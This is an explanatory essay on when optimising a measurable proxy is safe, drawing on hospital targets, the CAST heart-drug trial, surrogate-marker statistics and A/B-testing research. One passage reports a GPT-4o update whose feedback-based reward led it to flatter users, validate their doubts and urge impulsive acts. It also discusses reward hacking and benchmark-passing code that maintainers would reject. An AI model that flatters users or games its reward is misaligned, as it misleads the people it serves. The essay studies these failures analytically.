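# When is it safe to optimise a proxy instead of the true goal?

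## Proxies, true goals and three meanings of "safe"

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimise in place of a goal they cannot easily measure. Schools raise test scores to improve education, governments pursue GDP to improve welfare, and universities count citations because they want good research. The practice is old and hard to avoid, but it has a bad reputation, usually summed up as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody uses it as a target. The reputation is only partly deserved, because optimising some proxies has harmed the goal but optimising others has helped considerably, even as people gamed them.

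England's four-hour target for emergency departments seems to be one of the successes. The goal was good care, and the four-hour limit was arbitrary. From 2004 every public hospital had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of its emergency patients within four hours of arrival (the government relaxed the figure to 95% in 2010). Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12 a hospital that missed it in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, while its average revenue was $140 per patient.

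Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied how hospitals responded to the target. They found a very large spike in waiting times at four hours. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to the wards. The extra admissions used hardly any ward resources, so the economists interpreted them as placeholders that ended the measured wait. They also raised government payments to hospitals for inpatients by roughly 5%. Alongside this gaming, waits fell by 21 minutes for the patients whom the target affected, and their deaths within 30 days fell by 14% (by 3% after a year). The effects on deaths and waits both varied with how ill the patients were. The effect on admissions varied with how crowded the wards were, but the effect on deaths did not. This suggests that the shorter waits saved lives, rather than the extra admissions.

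These figures are estimates, not trial results. The target applied to the whole country at once and no systematic data on waits exist from before 2004, so the economists had to estimate how long waits would have been without the target, and to assume that the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to the rest. They tested that assumption on the patient characteristics they could observe, and it held reasonably well. The 2023 journal version keeps both headline figures.

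The second example went worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users also sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after its release.

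OpenAI blames the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only in part. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding flattery in check. The tests before release looked good, including one in which a small number of users tried the model and liked it. Thumbs-up rates were among the measures in that test, so it was poorly suited to exposing a fault that the ratings had helped to cause. Some expert testers, however, had said the model felt slightly off.

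### True goal, proxy and error

V is the true goal, meaning whatever the person optimising cares about, whether or not it can be measured. U is the proxy. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. The subtraction only makes sense if U and V are on a common scale. If the proxy is minutes of waiting and the goal is patients' health, somebody has to convert minutes into units of health before X means anything. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that the gap changes whenever the proxy's units or zero point change, so gaps on unrelated benchmarks must be calibrated before they can be compared.

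A large error alone is not a reason to reject a proxy. If U overstates V by the same amount for every option, both rank the options identically, so the option with the highest U also has the highest V. Optimising U can go wrong only if the error differs between options and tends to be large among the options the search favours.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming tasks that uses automated tests to decide whether an AI system's code change passes. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The test score therefore overstates usefulness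 by a lot. For someone who wants to optimise the score, it matters more whether systems that pass more tests also write more acceptable code, which is still an open question.

V is often hard to optimise directly because measuring it takes too much work. A maintainer's review takes skilled time for every change, whereas a test suite runs by itself. Often the measurement arrives too late, as when a doctor has to decide this afternoon but 30-day survival won't be known for a month. And often nobody can state V precisely enough to optimise it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call it impractical to write a reward function that perfectly captures a complex real-world task. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when proxies do harm, notes that finding out what really matters can itself be the part that takes the most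 resources.

### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a search favours high proxy scores. In best-of-n selection, for example, we draw n candidates from the baseline behaviour (what the person or system was doing before anyone optimised), score each with U, and keep the top scorer. When n = 1 there is no pressure, because the only candidate is kept whatever its score.

Now suppose that one answer in a thousand contains a trick that the scorer rates above every honest answer. With 16 candidates, an answer containing the trick wins about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it wins about 63% of the time. A proxy that worked well at low optimisation pressure can therefore fail at high pressure, even if the scorer and the source of the answers stay the same.

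Pressure takes other forms too: more rounds of training, a weaker penalty for straying from old habits, a bigger fine per late patient. To compare a number of candidates with an amount of training, researchers often measure how far the resulting behaviour has moved from the baseline. The usual measure is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the baseline produces output y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised behaviour produces it with probability π(y), then

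$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of the optimised behaviour from the baseline is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become than it was under the baseline, then averaging over the optimised behaviour's outputs. It is zero when the two behaviours are identical and infinite if the optimised behaviour ever does something that the baseline never would.

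For best-of-n the sum has a short answer. Let q be the share of baseline outputs that a candidate outscores, and suppose there are no ties. A candidate at level q wins only if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies that candidate's probability by n·qⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log q. Among winners log q averages −1/n, and the divergence comes to

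$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this expression is in general an upper bound. In natural logarithms it gives 1.84 for 16 candidates and 5.91 for 1,000, so drawing about sixty times as many samples raises the bound on the distance only about threefold. Both *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) use the bound to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which is the kind of comparison the measure is useful for.

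However, KL divergence does not measure danger. Wahi observes that a large move from the baseline may end where the scorer is still accurate, while a small one can reach an exploit.

### Three standards of safety

People who ask whether a proxy is safe to optimise may mean any of three things, and a proxy can be safe in one sense but not in another.

The most lenient meaning of "safe" is that the true goal, V, ends up higher than it was under the baseline behaviour. A stricter meaning is that optimisation stops before V begins to decline. Continuing past that point is over-optimisation, which can be recognised when the proxy, U, keeps rising from step to step while an independent assessment of V falls. A person can over-optimise and still end up with V above the baseline.

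The remaining standard is that the worst plausible result, rather than the average one, must be tolerable. Applying it requires someone to decide which results are plausible and which are tolerable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds this standard into training as a max-min problem. The inner step takes a policy (a rule for behaving) and looks for the true reward under which it would do worst, among those that correlate with the proxy. The outer step chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

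Some invented figures make the differences plain. Let V run from 0 to 100 and let anything below 40 be intolerable.

| Case | V at start | Highest V on the way | Expected V at end | Worst plausible V at end | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 70 | 60 | 45 | Beats the start; worst case tolerable |
| B | 50 | 65 | 65 | 5 | Beats the start; stops in time |
| C | 50 | 50 | 48 | 46 | Worst case tolerable |

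The four-hour target meets the lenient standard, if the estimate of deaths is right. The study provides little evidence about stopping in time, because hospitals faced only one threshold, and we can't tell whether a three-hour target would have saved more patients or fewer. It also doesn't rule out bad worst cases, because deaths can fall on average while a few people are seriously harmed. Gruber and colleagues cite a medical student's complaint that managers wanted patients out of the department as the deadline neared, even if they were having a heart attack.

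The right standard depends on the stakes. Improving on the starting point may well be enough when a change is easy to reverse, but if a bad outcome would be permanent, it would be reckless to settle for less than a tolerable worst case.

### Two ways to count the loss

Neth offers two quantities that sharpen the talk of success and failure. Let V* be the value of the true goal in the state that maximises the proxy, V₀ its value in the status quo, and V_max its value in the best attainable state. Then

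ideal proxy loss = V_max − V*

actual proxy loss = V₀ − V*

Ideal loss is what a person gives up by maximising the proxy instead of the true goal. Actual loss is what they give up by maximising the proxy instead of leaving things alone. Ideal loss is never smaller than actual loss, because the best attainable state is at least as good as the status quo.

Suppose that the best attainable V in case A is 80. Ideal loss is then 80 − 60 = 20, so by that measure the proxy has failed. Actual loss is 50 − 60 = −10, a gain of ten points over doing nothing. Much disagreement about whether a metric "works" may arise because critics compare the result with the best attainable value, while defenders compare it with doing nothing.

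Ideal loss is also the most that it is worth giving up to measure V and pursue it directly. If doing so lowers the result by 10 points, it yields 70, which beats the proxy's 60. If it lowers the result by 25, it yields 55, and the proxy is better. (Neth also gives conditions under which each loss must be positive.) Neither loss reflects the peak of 70 that case A passed on the way down to 60, so deciding when to stop requires separate evidence.

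### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Either wording implies that the link between U and V breaks, but not that V falls. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) collect cases from schools to sexual selection and stress that a proxy's failure is often only partial.

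The link between a proxy and the true goal can break in several ways, which need different checks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Selecting for a high proxy score U also selects for high noise X, so the winner's true value V will on average fall short of its score. The check is to estimate how much the top score overstates V and discount it by that amount.

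Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes U into a range where its usual relation to V no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. One therefore has to ask how large the error can get at such extremes, and keep the search within the range that somebody has examined.

In causal failure, U and V were correlated in the past, but the action taken raises U without affecting anything that raises V. For example, a teacher who alters the marks in the register improves the scores without teaching the students anything. The only way to tell whether raising U will raise V is to change U deliberately, preferably in an experiment, and see whether V changes.

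Adversarial failure requires other agents who have their own goals and respond to the proxy once it matters to them. When French officials in Hanoi offered a cent for every rat's tail in 1902, tailless rats began to appear around the city and some residents started breeding rats. Checking for this kind of failure means looking for easy ways to increase U that don't increase V, before anyone with a motive finds them.

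The four mechanisms often occur together, and regressional failure accompanies every inexact proxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that these mechanisms do not mean every proxy becomes harmful, but also that a positive correlation in past data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. A proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

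A general theorem would save a lot of this work. Karwowski and colleagues asked when a proxy is safe to maximise without constraint, and judged that reinforcement learning largely lacked rigorous answers to questions of that type. They then derived methods for their own setting, under their own assumptions. In other settings, the decision depends on checks of the particular proxy. If the plan is to change U, and not only to use it to choose among existing options, the causal check should arguably come first, because if raising U does nothing for V, raising it cautiously won't help either.

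## Does changing the proxy change the goal?

Pushing U up can make V fall, even if the two have always risen together. A well-known example is a trial of heart drugs that began in 1987.

### The CAST trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death. Several drugs suppress them, so it seemed reasonable to hope that the drugs would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The true goal, V, was survival, and the proxy, U, was the suppression of premature beats, which doctors could count with a portable heart monitor.

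Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, reports that 27 clinical centres took part. The patients had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that their average age was 61 and that they had had heart attacks between six days and two years earlier.

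Before randomising anyone, the doctors openly gave each patient the drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to see whether the premature beats subsided. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 1,727 of them, or 75%, responded to one of the drugs and went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to active drug or placebo. This makes CAST an unusually clean test of the proxy, because every patient in the comparison had a heart rhythm that the drugs could improve, at least at first. Nobody could blame a bad result on the drugs failing to reduce the premature beats.

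The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The final analysis also sorted the deaths by cause.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
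| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused most of the extra deaths. The comparison of moricizine with placebo continued until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part of the trial too.

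### How a correlated proxy misleads

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed how a surrogate (an early or cheap outcome used in place of the outcome of interest) can mislead about whether a treatment helps or harms. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns his analysis into three questions: could something else produce the correlation between surrogate and outcome, could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, and could the treatment change the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on the surrogate?

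When changing a proxy doesn't change the goal, it is usually because a common cause affects both. Suppose damaged heart muscle causes both premature beats and sudden death. Counting premature beats then helps identify patients at risk, but a drug that removes those beats doesn't repair the damage. Changing the proxy can also leave the goal unchanged when the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate step. For example, an infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that lowers the temperature will improve the reading whether or not it treats the infection. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an intermediary intervention.

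They add that even acting on a common cause of the proxy and the goal can make the proxy less reliable. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, pupils may do better on two different tests, but the remaining differences in scores will depend more on other factors, so one test will probably predict the other less well than before. The pupils may well have benefited, but the teacher has a poorer guide to what to do next.

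A common cause could explain why the CAST drugs did no good, but it can't by itself explain the extra deaths. If the premature beats had been a harmless symptom and the drugs had only suppressed them, patients in the two groups would have died at the same rate. So either the drugs harmed patients in some other way, or suppressing the beats was itself harmful to at least some patients. The final analysis did not explain the mechanism.

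Differences between people are easier to overlook because they can reverse the result even without a common cause or side effect. In an invented example, a school introduces a homework app. Half of the pupils study three hours more each week, but they already know the material and gain nothing from the extra hours. The other half get distracted and study one hour less, and each hour is worth two marks to them. Average study time rises by one hour, and an hour of study is worth one mark on average. But average marks fall by one, because the only pupils who benefit from studying now study less.

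If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", we can be more confident in the proxy. This is still a judgement that depends on how well someone understands the causes involved. The people who expected the CAST drugs to save lives would presumably have answered "probably not" too.

### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

Statisticians have tried to replace this judgement with tests. The most influential attempt is due to Ross Prentice, who proposed a definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. Textbooks usually give his criteria as four conditions:

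1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are associated.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the distribution of the true outcome.

The fourth condition is P(V | U, A) = P(V | U), where A is the treatment. It requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect, and is by far the hardest to meet. In CAST, two patients with equally few premature beats would have had to have the same chance of survival, whether or not a drug had kept the number down.

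The criteria have two weaknesses. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not equivalent to setting the surrogate by experiment, so a surrogate can meet the fourth criterion without being the means by which the treatment works. The second weakness is practical, because checking the second and fourth criteria requires data on V under the treatment, and anyone with enough of those data can judge the treatment without a proxy. The criteria are useful for a new treatment only if it works in the same way as the one already tested.

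They also don't establish the direction of the effect. A treatment can improve a surrogate that is correlated with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that it can happen even if raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average, as in the homework app example.

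### How strong the correlations would have to be

It is tempting to think that strong enough correlations would rule the paradox out. They would, but "strong enough" turns out to be very strong. Let a be the correlation between the treatment and U, b the correlation between U and V, and c the correlation between the treatment and V. If a trial assigns treatment at random, a positive c means that the treated group did better on average. For any three variables, a and b confine c to the range

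$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\le\; c\;\le\; ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

When a and b are both positive, the lower end of this range is above zero only if a²b² is larger than (1 − a²)(1 − b²). Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling a²b² from both sides leaves

$$a^2+b^2>1.$$

If a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, which most researchers would regard as respectable correlations, the sum of squares is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, which is less than 1, so c may not be positive. Under the formula, c can be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.92. If b were 0.7 instead, the sum would be 1.13 and c would have to be at least 0.13.

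In practice a is usually far below 0.8, because a single treatment explains only a little of the variation between people. With a = 0.1, b would have to exceed 0.995. Correlations that strong between a proxy and the true goal are very rare.

A sum below 1 is not evidence of harm, and most of the range from −0.12 to 0.92 is positive. The guarantee from a sum above 1 holds only if all three correlations refer to the same population, with the treatment already in use. If b comes from records that predate the treatment, the treatment may change b, and then even a correlation of 0.99 in those records guarantees nothing.

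Other conditions exclude the paradox without requiring such correlations. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three that are jointly sufficient. With or without the treatment, people with a higher surrogate must be more likely to have a good outcome. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average. And at any given level of the surrogate, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. If we raise the untreated group's surrogate values to match those of the treated group, outcomes can't get worse, by the first two conditions. If we then replace the untreated people at each surrogate level with treated people, outcomes again can't get worse, by the third.

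In CAST, the drugs suppressed premature beats, and patients with more of these beats died more often. If both patterns held throughout the trial, the increase in deaths means the third condition failed, so patients on the drugs died more often than patients on placebo with the same number of beats. The third condition is also the only one that nobody can check without measuring V under the new treatment.

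*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work from 2021 that bounds the share of people whose surrogate improves while their true outcome worsens, and work from 2025 on how well conclusions hold when a new study departs from the assumptions of the old one. Such methods can help work out how wrong an assumption would have to be before the decision changed.

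### The nail factory

So far the danger has been that a proxy has the wrong causal connection to the goal. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth asks what it takes for optimising a proxy to do harm at all. If the proxy U is the goal V plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the option with the highest U still tends to have a high V, and usually a higher one than an option picked at random. Wentworth concludes that "absent some much more substantive assumptions, there is no Goodhart effect".

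The assumptions that he proposes are causal. His example is the old story of the Soviet nail factory whose managers, judged on the number of nails, produced huge quantities of tiny useless ones. The value of the output depends on how many nails there are, how big they are and how strong they are. A simplified version of his diagram looks like this:

```
number of machines ---> number of nails ---> economic value
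                             ^                     ^
                             |                     |
mould shape -----------------+---> nail size ------+

|
other inputs --------> nail strength --------------+
```

If the managers use the number of nails only to decide how many machines to run, the proxy works well, because machines affect value only through the number of nails. If they also use it to choose the mould, they will choose a small one, which makes more nails but worse ones. The same proxy is therefore safe for one decision and unsafe for another. In general, a proxy is safe if the decision affects the goal only through the proxy. The drugs in CAST evidently affected survival in some way other than by suppressing premature beats, unless suppressing the beats was itself harmful.

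A path around the proxy isn't enough to cause harm. If the factory started with a randomly chosen mould, the nails would be as likely to be too big as too small, and pushing for more nails might also improve their size. But Wentworth expects harm in most real organisations because they have already made the changes that improve one thing without damaging another, since nobody objects to those. Only trade-offs remain, so any further gain in the proxy must make something else worse. Even then, the goal may rise for a while before it falls, for example if the factory was making too few nails because its workers were perfectionists.

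This last step is plausible, but Wentworth supports it with an argument about how businesses behave, not with data. England's emergency departments seem to be a partial exception. Under the four-hour target, waits and deaths both fell, which suggests the hospitals had room to improve care. However, the government also paid more for inpatients, so there may still have been a trade-off with spending.

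### Learning from past experiments

The nail factory is simple enough to diagram, but nobody can draw a complete diagram for a website with a hundred million users. However, a company that runs such a website may have run thousands of A/B tests, in which it shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. Each long test measures the change's effect on both the proxy and the goal. If the changes that improved the proxy more also improved the goal more, that is much better evidence that changing the proxy changes the goal than a correlation between users, because the tests measure the effects of actions.

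Medical researchers call the same idea trial-level surrogacy. According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, such an analysis must distinguish between treatments that affect survival entirely through the surrogate, partly through it, and independently of it.

The correlation between a proxy and the goal across users can have the opposite sign to the correlation between treatment effects on them across experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

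The obvious way to detect this is to plot the estimated effects from past experiments and fit a line, but the result is biased. By chance, one experiment's treated group will contain slightly keener users than its control group. Those users both click more and buy more, so the change appears to have improved both. With n users per experiment, split evenly, the covariance between the estimated effects is on average

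$$\text{covariance of true effects}+\frac{4}{n}\,\Omega,$$

where Ω is the covariance of the two metrics between users in the same group. Suppose that the true effects have a covariance of −1 and the second term is +3. The estimated effects then have a covariance of +2, and a harmful proxy looks like a good one. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help, because each brings the same bias. Making each experiment ten times larger reduces the second term to 0.3 and reveals the negative sign.

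Bibaut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Netflix, estimate the second term from the data on individual users and subtract it. They tested this on 96 comparisons from Netflix. With one million users per experiment, the uncorrected line was about 50% steeper than with 15 million, and the correction removed roughly 63% of the bias in the typical case. The true effects are unknown, so they used the corrected estimate from the full-size experiments as the benchmark. The test therefore shows whether the correction gives consistent results more than whether those results are accurate.

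The correction deals with noise, but the method still needs a causal assumption. Either the proxies carry the whole effect of every change on the true goal, or any effects that bypass the proxies are unrelated, across experiments, to the effects on the proxies. In the second case, the method recovers only the part of the effect that passes through the proxies. A change that, like encainide, improved the proxy but did harm by another route would still look like a success.

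A proxy also has to be sensitive enough to show something in a short experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true long-term effect. They show that

$$\text{quality}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise}/\text{signal}}},$$

where r is the correlation between the true effects on proxy and goal, "noise" is the variance of the measurement error within an experiment, and "signal" is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to another.

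The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. An accurate but noisy proxy, with r = 0.9 and a noise-to-signal ratio of 8, has a quality of 0.30. A cruder but steadier one, with r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44, has a quality of 0.42, so it is the better choice. With a hundred times as many users, both noise-to-signal ratios fall a hundredfold and the qualities become 0.87 and 0.50, which makes the accurate proxy much better.

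The Google and Google DeepMind researchers applied this to 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They combined three hand-picked metrics, with weights that depended on the size of each test, and judged the result on held-out tests. The combination reached a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method of combining the metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric.

These are real improvements, but from a low base. If the effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a formula in the paper gives a proxy with a quality of 0.302 about a 60% chance of having the same sign as the true long-term effect, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 60% includes tests in which the proxy barely moved, so decisions based on clear results should do better. The method also assumes that new experiments come from the same distribution as past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge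 is a strong assumption.

### The surrogate index and what companies have found

Many organisations have too few long experiments for any of this. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed an alternative, the surrogate index, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2026. An analyst uses records of people whose long-term outcomes are known to fit a model that predicts those outcomes from several short-term measures and background characteristics. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in a short experiment. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

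The index combines several proxies, so it can cover several paths to the goal, but it relies on all the assumptions this section has questioned. No unmeasured factor can affect both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The relationship between the measures and the outcome in the records must also hold in the experiment.

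*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence on how often these assumptions fail badly enough to matter. It reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants expected surrogate indices built from passive data to be biased, because people with more free time will use a service more both this week and next year. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on passive data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes the wrong sign. But biased estimates can still lead to good decisions. Two organisations reported that decisions based on their indices mostly agreed with those based on the long-term results.

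The participants also largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but much of the evidence concerns an easy kind of proxy, an early reading of the same metric that the company cares about later. It is weaker evidence for proxies that measure something different from the goal, such as premature heartbeats for death or clicks for satisfaction. The evidence is also selective, because companies tend to end obviously bad experiments early and keep the most important ones running.

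Two of the exceptions involved content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. The participants thought reversals were more common in three areas: changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive attempts to make money from game players.

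Sigerson and colleagues also describe how a proxy that past experiments support can fail once people start to aim at it. Suppose changes that brought more users back on day 7 in past experiments also brought more back on day 60. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. None of the past experiments worked that way, so the team can't use the old relationship to predict whether those users will still be there on day 60. Most participants would therefore trust a proxy only for experiments like those that validated it. Selecting the experiments that look best also inflates their estimated effects.

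Their main recommendation is to run at least a few long experiments, even if there are too few to build a proxy from. Fitting an index to experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components, but a single long experiment can show that an index predicts badly.

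## What the proxy leaves out

A proxy usually covers only part of the goal, even when raising it also raises something people care about. The number of nails mattered to the Soviet factory's output, but so did their size. Someone who optimises a proxy like this can raise it by sacrificing things it doesn't measure. How much harm this does depends mainly on how low those things can fall and what options the optimiser has.

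### The omitted-features model

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a simple model of the problem, in which the state of the world is a list of numerical features. V goes up whenever one feature goes up and the others stay the same. Each feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The features compete for resources. Raising any feature uses more resources, and only states whose total use is within a fixed limit are attainable. The proxy U depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. An optimiser then moves the world from one attainable state to another, along an unspecified route, until U is as high as possible.

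Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true goal, V, is the sum of these four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement.

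Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the site starts at invented values of 2 on both counted features and 6 on both uncounted ones, so V is 16. If the optimiser raises revenue and engagement evenly, it first uses up spare capacity and then takes resources from diversity and well-being. When all four features are at 5, V reaches its maximum of 20. The proxy is then only 10, and it can rise to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero. V would then also be about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

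In this model, every optimisation that settles at a final state ends with the uncounted features at their floors. If an uncounted feature were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing U, because the proxy doesn't count that feature. This would reduce the cost, leaving room to raise a counted feature and so increase U. The original state therefore couldn't have maximised U.

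This argument doesn't require V to depend on the features that the proxy counts, so, as Neth points out, it also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the goal. If we care only about x, but optimise y because the two have been correlated in the past, we can still lose x. When x and y compete for the same resources, fully optimising y pushes x to its minimum.

But an uncounted feature at its floor isn't always a loss. In another of Neth's examples, V is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy counts only y. With floors at zero, full optimisation ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where V is 10. No attainable state is better, because each unit of y adds twice as much to V as a unit of x and uses the same amount of the limit. We need a further condition to show that optimising the proxy does harm.

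### One proxy, two starting points

Neth's main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). V is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x+2^y\le 20.$$

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state divides the resources equally, so 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and V is about 6.64.

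Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Full optimisation drives y to zero, where 2ʸ is 1. That leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x and V are both about 4.25.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on where we start. From (3, 3), where V is 6, maximising the proxy lowers V by about 1.75. From (2, 2), where V is 4, it raises V by about 0.25. The ideal loss is about 2.40 in both cases.

The final figures hide what can happen on the way. Suppose the optimiser uses up the spare resources before it takes anything from y.

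| Start (x, y) | V at start | V when spare resources run out | V at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

From (2, 2), the optimiser can raise x to 4 without reducing y. Raising x by the last 0.25 then reduces y from 2 to 0. So this starting point meets the lenient standard of safety, but the optimiser has still gone much too far.

### Three conditions for harm

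Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition for harm is what Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of V we choose, the set of all states that reach at least that level within the resource limit (ignoring the floors) is closed and bounded. Roughly, if we keep changing the world in any one direction, we must eventually run out of resources or push V below the chosen level.

They prove that Compactness holds if and only if optimising every proxy that omits something can push V below any given level, provided that an uncounted feature has a low enough floor. In Neth's example, lowering the floor of y from −5 to −10 reduces V at the proxy's maximum from about −0.7 to about −5.7. The optimiser makes this further sacrifice of y for almost no gain in x.

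To apply this condition, a practitioner would ask whether returns diminish and how low the uncounted features can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that Compactness holds if the value of a little more of each feature, divided by its cost, shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. (They also assume that value and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature, and that the cost of a little more never approaches zero.)

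The first of Neth's two objections to Compactness is that it is too weak to show that V will fall. The original example satisfies it, but starting at (2, 2) still ends with a gain in V, because y can't go below zero. The theorem shows only that V would fall if the floor were low enough, and it may not be.

The second objection is that Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every goal that has a worst possible value. If V can never fall below some level, then every state within the resource limit reaches that level. If we ignore the floors, those states extend downward without limit, so the set isn't bounded. Many real goals have a worst value. A survival rate, for example, can't be less than zero. Neth shows that we can rescale x + y to lie between 0 and 1 without changing how the states rank. Optimising the proxy still leads to the same poor state, but Compactness no longer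 holds.

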